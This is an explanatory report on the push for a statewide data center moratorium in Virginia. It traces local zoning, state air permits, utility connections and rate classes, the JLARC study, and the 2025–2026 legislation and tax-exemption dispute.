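# The Campaign for a Statewide Data Center Moratorium in Virginia

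## How data centers are approved and powered in Virginia

In October 2026 Virginia lawmakers filed several bills for a moratorium, a legal halt on approving new data centers for a set time. Senate Bill 843, from Senators Russet Perry of Loudoun County and Danica Roem of Prince William County, would halt approvals from July 2027 until July 2030, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Residents marched for a moratorium that same month. Appalachian Voices' *March for a Moratorium* (2026) listed stops from Alexandria to Virginia Beach and Roanoke, and Nwoko's *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* (2026) reported a crowd of hundreds in Richmond on October 24.

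Senate Bill 843 would bind local governments; the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues air and water permits; and the State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates electric utilities. Each controls a different part of developing a data center, and some have far more freedom than others to refuse a project.

### What Virginia has, and where

A modern data center is a large industrial building full of servers, storage drives and network hardware. It looks much like a warehouse from the outside but uses far more electricity. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reports that a small data center needs 5 to 20 megawatts (MW) of power and a larger one needs 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW. Nearly all of a data center's power goes to the computers and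 the equipment that cools them. Operators keep diesel generators on site to prevent interruptions if the grid fails. The median site has 35 generators, each about the size of a trailer.

The data center industry grew by serving websites, video streaming and online business. AI has increased its demand for electricity in two ways: companies want more computing, and AI servers rely on graphics processors that draw more power than ordinary chips. AI also gives companies more choice of location. Bank transactions need a nearby data center to shorten the distance the signal travels, but a company can train a language model wherever it finds land and power. *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* (2026), from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, describes power as now the main factor in choosing a site.

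Virginia has more operating and planned data centers than any other state. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* counted 398 in operation and 287 planned as of February 19, 2026. Texas, in second place, had 296 and 170. News stories often round Virginia's figures to "over 400" and "about 280". The planned figure includes both buildings under construction and land that a company is holding for later use. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia's Rapid Data Center Growth Faces Possible Speed Bumps* (2025) gave a total of more than 450 data centers a year earlier, while JLARC found about 340 buildings on 150 sites in 2024. Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts as one data center. Power use is a steadier measure, and JLARC estimated that Virginia's data centers used about 5,050 MW, roughly the needs of 2 million households.

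About 80 percent of Virginia's data center industry is in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties in Northern Virginia. Loudoun has around half, much of it in "Data Center Alley", north of Dulles International Airport. The cluster goes back to government computing contractors and an internet exchange point that opened in the 1990s. Fiber lines, cheap power, open land and federal customers drew more companies, and in 2010 the state exempted their equipment from sales tax.

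The industry is spreading south. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) still lists far more entries for Loudoun than for any other county, but the permits from 2025 and 2026 include sites in Stafford, Spotsylvania, Caroline, Louisa and Hanover counties, between Washington and Richmond.

### The local vote, and projects that never face one

County and city zoning ordinances divide land into districts and list what owners may build in each. If a district prohibits data centers, a company that wants to build one there must request a rezoning. If the district allows them only with special permission, the company must apply for a special exception or special use permit, depending on the locality's term. The elected board of supervisors in a county, or the elected council in a city, normally decides both kinds of request, though it may delegate special permits to an appointed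 board of zoning appeals. Rezonings require a public hearing, and special permit requests often get one.

Officials have more discretion in this decision than at any other step. They can reject a project or approve it with conditions, such as lower buildings or a wider gap between the buildings and the property line. The county's long-term plan guides them but does not bind them. Loudoun's supervisors, for example, approved the True North project on land where the county's plan did not support data centers, after their staff had recommended denial.

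A by-right project needs no special approval because the zoning ordinance already lists data centers among the uses its district allows. The county cannot ask for anything the ordinance does not already require. If the ordinance requires a 40-foot setback from the property line, the county cannot demand a larger one, though the developer can volunteer it. Heckt (2026), in *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*, described one such project in Ashland, a very large data center going up a few hundred feet from an animal shelter. There had been no public hearing or vote on it.

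Several counties gave up their say over individual data centers because they had a different kind of building in mind. Ten years before JLARC's study, data centers were much smaller and resembled office blocks. Loudoun treated them as offices. Fairfax treated them as telecommunications facilities until 2021, which let companies build them in some residential and office districts. Elected officials in these counties made their choice when they wrote the ordinance, and the people who now live next door had no later chance to object.

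Counties have been ending by-right approval of data centers. By March 2025, only three Loudoun districts still allowed data centers by right, and the county was considering requiring a special exception in those too, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). *Some Virginia localities are ending "by right" regulations for data centers* (Pope, 2026) reported the same change elsewhere. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, a summary by the law firm Venable, says Prince William and Frederick counties told their staff in the summer of 2026 to draft such changes.

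Whether or not a project required a vote, it then needs a site plan, which shows the detailed layout of buildings, roads, drainage and landscaping. Local staff check whether the plan complies with the ordinance and with any conditions the elected officials set, though in some smaller counties DEQ checks the stormwater part. If the plan complies, staff have little ground to refuse it. According to Venable, when Loudoun's supervisors asked in July 2026 about pausing applications, County Attorney Leo Rogers warned them that a pause probably could not apply to projects that staff approve without the board.

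### The air permit

Before a company installs generators at a data center, it needs a state air permit from DEQ. This usually involves what Virginia DEQ's *Air Permits* calls minor new source review, which covers new stationary sources of pollution and changes to existing ones. The locality must also certify the site. For example, Vantage applied in March 2023 for 42 diesel generators and eight gas turbines at a data center in Sterling, Loudoun County (Virginia DEQ, 2026). The county sent DEQ a site form that month and an updated certification in July, and DEQ issued the permit.

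DEQ has much less discretion to refuse a permit than a board of supervisors has to refuse a project. Virginia Mercury (2024) reported that DEQ withholds a permit if the facility would push emissions above state or federal air quality limits. A company that passes this technical test has a strong claim to its permit, even if the whole neighborhood objects. DEQ's influence is mainly over the permit's terms, which set the pollution controls the generators must have, how many hours they may run, and how much they may emit in a year. Most existing generators may run only in emergencies and for routine testing.

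DEQ recently tightened its standard for data center generators. For applications that arrive on or after July 1, 2026, it presumes that the generators need catalysts and filters, or something equivalent, to cut nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and soot. Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental news service, obtained state records showing 19 applications filed that spring in time for the older standard, nearly two thirds of them in the last two weeks of June. The application for the largest new campus, in Appomattox County, was for 280 generators. A moratorium with an announced starting date would likewise give developers a reason to file before it took effect.

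Water permitting is a smaller obstacle for most projects. DEQ requires permits for large withdrawals from rivers and groundwater, but most data centers do not need one because they buy their water from a local utility.

### Getting the power

The company also needs a utility to supply its electricity. In much of the state that is Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electric utility; elsewhere it is Appalachian Power or a customer-owned cooperative. A Virginia utility has a legal duty to serve any customer in its territory, so Dominion cannot refuse to serve a data center because it thinks the state would be better off without it.

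A utility can control when a large new customer is connected. For each one, the company that owns the transmission lines (high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances) studies whether the existing system can carry the extra load. If the system needs upgrades, the utility may delay the connection until they are finished. In 2022 Dominion stopped connecting new data center load in Loudoun for three months because the transmission lines there had no spare capacity. In July 2024 it told customers that large connections anywhere in its transmission zone would take 12 to 36 months longer. JLARC considered a utility's power to delay connections fairly clear when there are too few transmission lines, but less clear when there are too few power plants.

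A major new transmission line needs approval from the State Corporation Commission (SCC). The utility, not the data center company, applies for a certificate of public convenience and necessity. The proceeding resembles a court case, with expert witnesses, cross-examination and public testimony. To approve the line, the commission must find, among other things, that the line is needed, that it will not materially harm the reliability of the grid, and that the plan avoids or minimizes damage to scenery, historic places, the environment and human health. Commission staff also check whether a cheaper fix, such as putting better wire on an existing line, would be enough.

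The SCC has discretion over whether to approve the transmission line, but it does not review the data center itself. The utility justifies the line with its model of future load, which can include a data center that a county has already approved. The county may testify or join the case as a party, but it has no vote, and an SCC certificate is generally treated as satisfying local plans and ordinances. Counties keep zoning power over substations, where the voltage is lowered for the customer, and over power plants, most of which also need state approval.

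Some people who spoke to JLARC wanted the state to decide whether to meet a data center's demand at all, not only how to meet it. JLARC said the SCC could in theory hear such cases, but that this would break with how American utilities have always worked and might not survive a legal challenge. At the time, the elected board was the only body in the approval process with broad power to consider whether a particular data center should exist, and no body considered that question for by-right projects.

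PJM is the organization that runs the grid and the wholesale power market in Virginia and neighboring states. Each year, it and the transmission owners study the combined effect of expected growth and decide which new lines the region needs. PJM also studies most large new power plants before they connect. It cannot order anyone to build a plant or stop an owner from closing one, and it does not decide whether data centers are approved. Federal regulators oversee PJM, so Virginia cannot change PJM's rules.

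These steps overlap but take different amounts of time. A builder can finish a data center in 12 to 18 months, while a major transmission line often takes five to seven years and a power plant at least five. A project can therefore have every local approval and still wait years for full power.

### Who pays for the lines and plants

Utilities recover their costs through customers' bills, at rates the SCC reviews. They sort customers into classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users, and try to charge each class roughly what it costs to serve. The cost of a substation that serves one data center is easy to assign, and Dominion's contracts require minimum payments that cover it. Big transmission lines and power plants serve the whole system, so the utility spreads their cost across all classes by a formula based on use. When JLARC studied Dominion's rates in 2024,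 households paid 55 percent of transmission-related costs, and the class that included most data centers paid 16 percent. Under those shares, if a new line had added $10 million a year to transmission costs, households would have paid about $5.5 million of it, even if the line had been built for data centers.

The shares shift toward data centers as they use more of the system, but only when the utility and its regulators reset the rates, which happens every year or two. This is how JLARC could find that data centers were paying their full cost of service and also expect their growth to raise other people's bills. The SCC has since created a separate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers. As of November 2026, an effort to assign those customers more of the cost of transmission lines was still under way.

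## The state study and the first regulatory bills, 2023 to 2025

In January 2023 Danica Roem, then a member of the House of Delegates, asked the legislature to approve HJ522, a resolution requesting that the Virginia Department of Energy study how data centers statewide affected the environment, the economy, energy resources and the state's ability to meet its carbon-reduction goals. The House defeated it on January 30, according to Potomac Local's *Virginia House Republicans kill bill to study data center impacts statewide*. Supervisors in Roem's home county, Prince William, had recently marked more than 800 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield for data centers.

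In 2023 the General Assembly extended the sales tax exemption for data center equipment, which was due to end in 2035. The new end date was 2040 for any company that invests at least $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, and 2050 for one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) reported that by the end of 2024 the extension applied only to Amazon Web Services.

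Legislators came to support a study within the year. On December 11, 2023, the members of JLARC, nearly all of them legislators, directed their staff to review the industry. Their order added household electric rates, noise, property values, local zoning and the tax exemption to the topics in Roem's resolution.

In the 2024 session, lawmakers filed numerous bills that could have restricted the industry but referred most of them to JLARC, according to McGuireWoods' *Virginia Finalizes Review of Data Center Industry, Offering Guidance for 2025* (2024). JLARC's study, which began in May, gave lawmakers a reason to put off the bills. The resolution ordering the study predates the session, so the bills did not prompt it, although DLA Piper's *Recent legislative and local actions affecting data center development in Virginia* (2025) says the General Assembly ordered it after they appeared.

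### JLARC's forecast of power demand

JLARC published its findings on December 9, 2024. Its staff had interviewed 165 people and organizations, including residents, data center companies, utilities and local officials. They also collected water records from six utilities, emissions data from DEQ, and spending and job figures from companies that use the tax exemption. The Weldon Cooper Center at the University of Virginia forecast electricity demand and estimated the industry's economic effects. The consulting firm Energy + Environmental Economics modeled the power grid and customers' bills.

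The demand forecast was a statistical projection from past electricity sales. It left out developers' requests to utilities for power because some are speculative and could have inflated the forecast. But past sales reflect little of the growth in AI, a limit JLARC acknowledged.

The study's main result was for "unconstrained" demand, the power customers would use if utilities could build everything needed to supply it. Virginia's demand was flat from 2006 to 2020, but unconstrained demand would double within ten years, mostly because of data centers. It could triple by 2040, according to Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report*.

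JLARC doubted that utilities could build that fast, so it also modeled half of unconstrained demand. It assumed half to provide a lower case for comparison, not to predict how much construction limits would slow growth. It modeled a third case, with no new data centers, to separate the industry's effect from everything else.

| JLARC's estimates | Unconstrained demand | Half of unconstrained demand |
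|---|---|---|
| New generating capacity in Virginia, 2025 to 2040 | 54,100 to 56,300 MW | 31,200 to 34,700 MW |
| Part of that due to data centers | 34,300 to 35,600 MW | 12,700 to 12,800 MW |
| Power imported from other states by 2040 | More than doubles | Rises by more than half |
| Added monthly cost for a typical Dominion household, 2030 | $22 to $23 | $6 to $7 |
| Added monthly cost for a typical Dominion household, 2040 | $33 to $37 | $14 |

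The ranges depend on whether utilities meet the Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law that phases out carbon-emitting power plants. For comparison, the state had about 36,000 MW of generating capacity when JLARC did its study. The new capacity figures are large partly because they count each plant's maximum output, and a Virginia solar farm averages about a quarter of its maximum.

Without the clean energy law, meeting unconstrained demand would take a large new gas plant almost every year for 15 years. With the law, the state would need more offshore wind than all the sites secured so far could hold. JLARC called this very difficult. Even meeting the lower demand case would require a large gas plant every two years, matching Dominion's fastest recent pace. If construction fell behind, utilities would probably keep old plants open longer and make new data centers wait. JLARC recommended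 that the legislature confirm utilities' authority to delay service to large customers, but not to refuse it.

JLARC cited a market report that counted 4,400 MW of data centers under construction or in earlier development in Virginia. A year later the Piedmont Environmental Council (2025), a conservation group critical of the industry's growth, put the additional demand at 47,000 MW. The two figures probably measure different things, since a total that large is likely to include capacity that companies have requested but may never use. The newer figure makes JLARC's count of coming projects obsolete, but it does not prove that JLARC's forecast of actual use was wrong.

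### What households would pay

The household estimate is for a Dominion customer who uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. In 2023 that customer paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission. The increases in the table include only the part JLARC attributed to data centers and are in 2024 dollars, so they exclude later inflation.

News reports often used the $37 figure, which is based on utilities completing the very difficult build-out and also meeting the clean energy law. The $14 figure is based on much less growth. Both exclude local distribution costs and many of the transmission lines that Dominion would need within its own territory, because the modelers could not easily predict those projects, so the real increase for a given amount of growth could be higher than JLARC's estimate.

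Households would pay a share of the cost of new plants and lines, and they would also pay more for power if supply became scarce. Slower data center growth in Virginia would not fully protect them. JLARC noted that data centers could go to other states in the PJM region and raise prices throughout the shared market.

JLARC also warned that a utility might build a power plant for data centers that never opened or that closed after a few years, leaving the remaining customers to pay for it. JLARC recommended that the legislature order Dominion to write a plan for this risk. It suggested long contracts with minimum payments, and cited a proposal by the utility AEP Ohio to charge large data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they expected to need.

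### Jobs, taxes, water and noise

JLARC estimated that data centers supported about 74,000 jobs in Virginia and $9.1 billion a year in economic output, each just over 1 percent of the state total. These figures include suppliers and the shops and restaurants where workers spend their pay. Construction accounted for 59,000 of the jobs. A typical building has up to 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running, half of them contractors. Virginia would therefore have to keep building data centers to keep most of these jobs.

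For some counties the property tax matters more than the jobs. Data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun's local revenue in fiscal year 2023 and 7 percent of Prince William's. They also need few public services, since they bring few new residents or schoolchildren.

The sales tax exemption saved the industry $928 million that year. The state's share was $683 million, while its next-largest business incentive cost $74 million. The state got back about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar it gave up, slightly more than the 41-cent average for Virginia's incentives. JLARC said legislators could extend the exemption to 2050 to keep the industry growing, let it end in 2035 to slow growth, or replace it with a partial exemption. It also warned that if the industry shrank, other customers would pay more for power, because fewer large users would share the cost of existing plants and lines.

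JLARC found data centers' water use sustainable for the time being. Most buildings used no more water than a large office building, about 6.7 million gallons a year, but a few used far more, including one that used 243 million gallons in 2023. The industry used 2.1 billion gallons, over a third of it reclaimed wastewater, and accounted for less than half a percent of the water withdrawn in the state. The local share was sometimes much higher. At one of the six utilities JLARC studied, data centers used 21 percent of the water, not counting reclaimed water.

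Noise was a serious problem for a minority of neighbors. JLARC identified at least 15 data center sites, a tenth of the total, where residents had complained of a constant hum. Some reported migraines and lost sleep. The sound usually measured 40 to 59 decibels, which rarely broke local limits of 55 or 60. Most counties measure noise on a scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, which make up much of a data center's sound. State law caps the civil penalty for breaking a noise ordinance at $500. More complaints seemed likely, since 29 percent of sites were already within 200 feet of land zoned for homes and developers were running short of better locations.

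### What JLARC recommended about local control

JLARC concluded that the state should leave decisions about individual data centers to counties and cities. It reasoned that local officials know the sites, that most data centers did not disturb their neighbors, and that the counties that had made poor decisions were already changing their rules. It would support state intervention only if local policies caused significant harm, such as a threat to residents' health or safety.

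This argument is stronger for noise and building heights than for electricity. A county that approves a data center collects property tax from it, while customers across Dominion's territory share the cost of the power plants and lines that supply it. JLARC addressed that problem separately, in its advice on electric rates and the tax exemption.

JLARC did want the state to clarify what local governments may do. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers the state has given it. Officials in several places were unsure whether they could require an estimate of a project's water use or a study of its likely noise. JLARC recommended that the legislature expressly allow both, and also let localities set limits on low-frequency noise and enforce them through zoning.

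None of JLARC's eight recommendations or ten further policy options was a moratorium. The closest option was to let the tax exemption end in 2035, which JLARC expected to slow and perhaps stop the industry's growth.

### The 2025 session and the veto

Legislators filed more than 40 data center bills for the session that opened a month after the study came out. Both chambers passed four, and three reached Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, according to DLA Piper. Two of the three were identical: HB1601, from Delegate Josh Thomas of Prince William County, and SB1449, from Senator Adam Ebbin of Alexandria.

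The third, HB2084, was much weaker by the time it passed. Delegate Irene Shin first wrote it to find out whether other customers were subsidizing power for data centers. The version that passed covered only whether utilities' customer classes were reasonable, and did not mention data centers. Legislators also used the state budget to order another review of the sales tax exemption.

HB1601 would have required a county or city to obtain a study of the noise at homes and schools within 500 feet before approving a rezoning, special exception or special use permit for a new data center. The bill covered facilities that need at least 100 MW, Cardinal News reported. The locality could also have required studies of the effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests, according to WTOP's *Virginia data center reform bill vetoed by Gov. Youngkin* (2025). Utilities would have had to tell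 the locality whether the project needed a new substation.

Under the bill, officials could still have approved any project, even one whose noise study found serious problems. The study requirement also applied only to projects that needed one of those approvals, so a by-right data center could have gone ahead without a study.

Youngkin returned the bill in March with two amendments. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, one made the assessments optional for localities, and the other added a reenactment clause, so the law would take effect only if the 2026 General Assembly passed it again. The first would have brought the bill closer to JLARC's advice, which was to allow localities to require noise studies rather than force them to. The second would have delayed any change by at least a year. Thomas called the delay "disappointing", according to FFXnow's *Gov. Youngkin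 rejects bipartisan data center reform measure* (2025).

The legislature rejected the amendments, according to McGuireWoods' *Virginia Governor Returns Data Center Bill to Assembly, Regulations Pending* (2025). Youngkin vetoed the bill on May 2. In his veto statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin Vetoes Bipartisan Data Center Reform Bill* (2025), he said the bill "limits local discretion and creates unnecessary red tape." Ebbin replied that it would have helped localities by giving them important information.

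Youngkin's objection had some basis, since the bill took away a county's choice to skip the noise study. But it required no other assessment and left the decision on the project to local officials. Siting bills returned in the 2026 session, alongside a larger dispute over the tax exemption.

### A rate class for the largest customers

The most substantial change of 2025 came on November 25, when the Virginia State Corporation Commission decided Dominion's two-year rate case. Its *Final Order* (2025) raised a typical household's monthly bill by $11.24 in 2026 and by another $2.36 in 2027, less than Dominion had requested. The commission attributed the increase partly to the rising cost of materials and labor, so the increase does not measure what data centers cost households.

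The same order created the GS-5 rate class, which starts on January 1, 2027. It covers customers that reserve or use at least 25 MW on one site and have a load factor of at least 75 percent. Load factor is average power use divided by peak use, so the class applies to customers that run near full power day and night, as data centers do.

A GS-5 customer must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it has reserved for transmission and distribution, and 60 percent for generation, even if it uses less. If a data center reserves 100 MW but uses only 50 MW, Dominion will bill it for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented monthly prices of $5,000 per megawatt for transmission and distribution together and $10,000 per megawatt for generation.

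- Transmission and distribution: 85 MW × $5,000 = $425,000
- Generation: 60 MW × $10,000 = $600,000
- Total: $1,025,000 a month

Without the minimums, the customer would pay for 50 MW of each, or $750,000. Dominion might otherwise have had to recover the remaining $275,000 from other customers. If the data center used 70 MW, it would pay for 70 MW of generation, because that is above the minimum, but still for 85 MW of transmission and distribution.

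Customers that sign up in 2027 or later must also commit to a 14-year contract, which can include up to four years to reach full power. A company that closes early owes an exit fee equal to the minimum payments for the remaining years, unless another customer takes over its capacity. Customers must also put up collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100 MW data center, though strong credit can reduce that by up to 70 percent. With three years' notice, a customer can give up a fifth of its reserved power for free.

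The minimum payments also apply to many existing data centers, but customers that Dominion served before 2016 are exempt. Most large customers that buy their generation from another supplier will also owe the generation minimum. JLARC had warned that everyone else could end up paying for plants that Dominion had built to serve such customers.

The rate case also complicated JLARC's finding that data centers paid their full cost of service. JLARC had studied GS-4, an older class that combined most data centers with other large users. In Dominion's figures for 2024, the customers that would move to GS-5 earned the company a return of 6.28 percent, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, while those staying in GS-4 earned it 20.75 percent. The older class as a whole could therefore appear to cover its costs even though its largest users contributed much less than the rest. The gap was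 similar for transmission costs alone, although the SCC noted that it sets transmission rates by a different method from the one used for these figures.

The commission did not settle how to divide the cost of new power plants and transmission lines among customer classes. It ordered Dominion to bring three alternative formulas for power plant costs to its next two-year review, in 2027, and to propose new ones for transmission in its next annual filing. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) welcomed the stronger financial requirements, while Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) objected to the delay. GS-5's minimum charges protect other customers when a data center uses less power than it reserved. They have no effect when it uses the full amount, and households' share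 of the cost then depends on the formulas the commission has yet to choose.

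## The first moratorium bill and the tax dispute, January to July 2026

On January 23, 2026, Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat from Fairfax County, introduced House Bill 1515, the first bill for a statewide moratorium on data centers. It was much blunter than her 2025 bill on who pays for data centers' power. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) contained only one operative sentence and a definition borrowed from the tax code.

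That sentence would have barred counties, cities and towns from giving final approval to a rezoning, special exception, special use permit, site plan or plan of development (some localities' name for a site plan) for a new data center. The halt would have ended when utilities had fulfilled all pending interconnection requests from data centers or on July 1, 2028, whichever came first. New Virginia laws usually take effect on July 1, so the halt could have lasted two years at most.

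Shin's bill included site plans, which local staff must approve even for by-right projects, so it covered the projects that the 2025 siting bill had missed. A company that had won rezoning but did not yet have an approved site plan would also have had to wait, even though elected officials had already voted for its project.

The bill barred localities only from granting final approval, so they could still have reviewed applications and held hearings. DEQ could still have issued air permits, and the SCC could still have approved transmission lines. Companies with all their local approvals could have kept building.

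### Whether the queue could ever empty

HB1515 did not specify whether "all pending requests" meant only those on file when the law took effect or also included later ones. Companies could still request power under the bill, so if later requests counted, a single data center waiting anywhere in the state would have kept the halt in force. The bill also did not designate anyone to declare that utilities had met the condition.

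Data center requests were arriving much faster than Dominion could fill them. Virginia Business reported 40,000 MW of requests as of December 2024, citing testimony from Stan Blackwell, who directs Dominion's data center practice. In early 2026, a coalition of conservation groups put the figure at 47,000 MW in Virginia Conservation Network's *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026). By that summer it was 53,800 MW, including 5,300 MW that Dominion had added since January, according to *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale* (Tucker, 2026).

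Actual use grew far more slowly than requests. Dominion's data centers used 3,583 MW in 2024, and *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell 2025) projected about 4,200 MW for 2025. That would be an increase of about 600 MW, compared with a 7,000 MW increase in requests over roughly a year.

A halt might have slowed new requests for power, since a company has less reason to reserve power for a building it cannot get approved. But it would also have given developers with approved sites a reason to keep their requests open, because a longer halt would have kept competitors out.

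Even if only the requests on file at the start counted, there would have been too many to clear by July 2028. Virginia Conservation Network said that about 10,000 MW of the 47,000 MW had reached the final contract stage. At 600 MW a year, Dominion would need more than 16 years to fill those contracts alone. This probably overstates the delay, because a utility might count a request as fulfilled once it connects a building, well before the building reaches full power, and because Dominion could speed up. But transmission lines are slow to build, and some customers in Northern Virginia already faced waits of seven years. On either reading of the bill, the halt would almost certainly have lasted until the July 2028 date, so HB1515 was in practice a two-year moratorium.

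### The case for the bill and the February vote

Conservation groups presented HB1515 as a way to bring order to the queue for power connections. Art Howe of SaveOrangeCountyVA, a residents' group, wrote in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB1515 that Dominion decides whom to connect first by engineering constraints, not by who applied first. As a result, he wrote, some projects wait seven years while others connect within months, and speculators propose projects near transmission lines, hoping to move ahead. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council called HB1515 "a pro-orderly development bill." Developers who already had their approvals would have faced fewer new rivals for power.

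The bill would have done this only indirectly, since it did not change the order in which Dominion connects customers. A developer with approvals could still have moved ahead of one who had waited longer. Speculators could also have kept buying land for projects they hoped to get approved after July 2028.

Residents who wrote to the House mostly had other reasons. Many lived in Goochland County, west of Richmond, where supervisors had voted in November 2025 for a special district to attract technology companies. One couple had bought a new house there four months before the county announced the plan, and a developer now wanted to build eight data centers next door. Commenters from the Roanoke area objected that Botetourt County had spent a year and a half on a deal with Google without asking the public, and worried about how much of their drinking water the project would use. Others cited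 electric bills, diesel exhaust and lost farmland. A Stafford resident warned that customers could be left paying for power lines and plants if the boom ended.

HB1515 did not require the research or stricter rules that several of these people expected the pause to produce. It would have given legislators two years to write rules, but if they had not done so, localities could have resumed approvals in July 2028 under the same laws.

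Nearly all the comments favored the bill, and some repeated the conservation groups' talking points word for word, so they are better evidence of organized support than of general opinion. A Christopher Newport University poll from early February found that 81 percent of Virginians wanted a law requiring noise studies for data centers near homes or schools, and 69 percent wanted to keep data centers at least a mile from parks and historic sites, according to Cardinal News (2026). Those questions were about where and how to build, so the answers do not show support for a halt.

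On February 2 a subcommittee of the House Rules Committee recommended carrying HB1515 over to the 2027 session, and the full committee did so on February 6. The nonpartisan Virginia Public Access Project's bill history, *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026), lists both as voice votes, which leave no record of how each member voted.

### What happened to the other data center bills

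HB1515 was one of 61 bills directly related to data centers that legislators considered in the 2026 session, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState (2026). They sent 15 to Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who succeeded Youngkin in January. MultiState treated the other 46 as carried over to 2027, but Cardinal News reported that at least one had died in the Senate and that the House had tabled another.

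Delegate Josh Thomas's HB155 would also have let the state stop projects, though one at a time. A new data center that needed more than 25 MW, including one built by right, would have had to get a certificate from the SCC. The commission would have considered the effect on other customers' bills, the environment and public health, and whether the grid had enough capacity. Neither MultiState nor Cardinal News mentions HB155 in its account of the bills that passed.

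The main siting dispute was between two Prince William County Democrats. Thomas's HB153 revived the site assessment bill that Youngkin had vetoed in 2025. Senator Danica Roem wanted to go further, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 94* (2026), as she introduced it, would have confined data centers to land zoned for industry. Roem told Cardinal News that the sponsors of the 2025 bill had compromised in good faith and "got screwed in the end."

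The House passed Thomas's bill 90 to 7, while the Senate passed Roem's by only 21 to 18. The House then replaced her text with its own, the Senate rejected the change, and six legislators met to negotiate. Republican Bill Stanley, one of the three senators in the group, opposed the industrial zoning rule, and the negotiators dropped it. On March 14, SB94 passed the House 91 to 4 and the Senate 29 to 10, according to the bill tracker PRIA. Henrico Citizen's *Data center bills dominated this year's General Assembly. Here's what passed* (2026) reports that Roem called the result "the bare minimum" but said it was what could get enough votes. Spanberger approved both bills in April, and the identical laws took effect on July 1.

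The law, *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (Code of Virginia, 2026), closely follows the vetoed bill. It requires the same noise study for facilities of 100 MW or more and lets localities ask for the same additional studies. The utility must report which substations it would use and the voltage of the transmission service.

The law adds a study to permits that already existed, although MultiState described it as a new permit process. Like the vetoed bill, it lets officials approve a project whatever the study finds, and it does not apply to by-right projects. Only power from a utility counts toward the 100 MW threshold, so a developer that generates much of its own electricity could fall below it. The law also exempts expansions of less than 100 MW at approved sites.

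Legislators also returned to the question of how to divide the cost of new infrastructure, which the SCC had left open in its November 2025 order. HB1393 and a similar Senate bill, SB253, direct Dominion to propose that its largest customers, the class the SCC calls GS-5, pay more of the cost of buying power capacity and building distribution lines. The requirement covers rate cases that begin between January 2027 and July 2033. MultiState wrote that HB1393 effectively makes these customers pay, but the SCC must still approve the change.

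Other bills that passed both chambers would require water utilities to report how much they supply to data centers (SB553) and require cleaner backup generators in new air permits (HB507). Shin had more success with HB1191, which lets large customers, including data centers, invest in new energy infrastructure. The Virginia Governor's Office listed it among the laws taking effect July 1. Legislators postponed SB339 until 2027. That bill would order the SCC to examine whether other customers subsidize power for the largest ones.

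### The dispute over the sales tax exemption

Legislators could leave most of these questions for another year, but the future of the sales tax exemption became tied to the state budget, which had to be in place by July 1. A company generally qualifies for the exemption by investing at least $150 million in a data center, creating at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage, and signing an agreement with the state's economic development agency. It then pays no sales tax on servers, software, cooling equipment or backup generators. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) lists these conditions and reports that companies made $33.2 billion in exempt purchases in fiscal year 2025.

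At the 5.3 percent sales tax rate that news reports used, the tax on those purchases would have been about $1.76 billion. Senator Louise Lucas, who led the Senate's budget work, put the annual loss at $1.6 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) valued the exemption at nearly $2 billion for fiscal 2025. The estimates may differ in how they treat local and regional sales taxes. All are far above the $928 million that JLARC reported for fiscal 2023.

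The Senate's budget would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early. The House would have kept it under new conditions, which DLA Piper (2026) set out:

- Companies would have had to remove on-site power plants that emit carbon dioxide, except backup generators, by July 1, 2027.
- They would have had to meet clean energy targets ten years earlier than Dominion must.
- They would have had to install backup generators that meet the strictest federal standard, called Tier 4, by July 1, 2031.

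DLA Piper thought the House plan preserved the exemption "in name." Under the plan's first condition, a site like Vantage's in Sterling, which has eight gas turbines, would have had about a year to find other power or lose the exemption. HB897, a separate House bill with similar conditions, had already died in the Senate.

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the dispute was largely among Democrats. Lucas said companies would keep building data centers in Virginia without the exemption. House Speaker Don Scott said that ending it would cost union construction jobs, and the state's largest electrical workers' union joined the industry in defending the exemption. Spanberger argued that Virginia should honor its contracts with businesses. Her objection had some force because companies had signed agreements with the state to qualify. The repeal never passed, so no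 court had to decide whether those agreements would have prevented it.

Both sides relied on JLARC's 2024 estimate that the state got back 48 cents for each dollar of tax it gave up. In November 2026, JLARC staff put the return at 22 cents. They estimated that companies had saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, while the business attracted by the exemption had brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The new figure strengthens the case for repeal in terms of the state's own budget, but it excludes local property taxes, the main public benefit in counties such as Loudoun.

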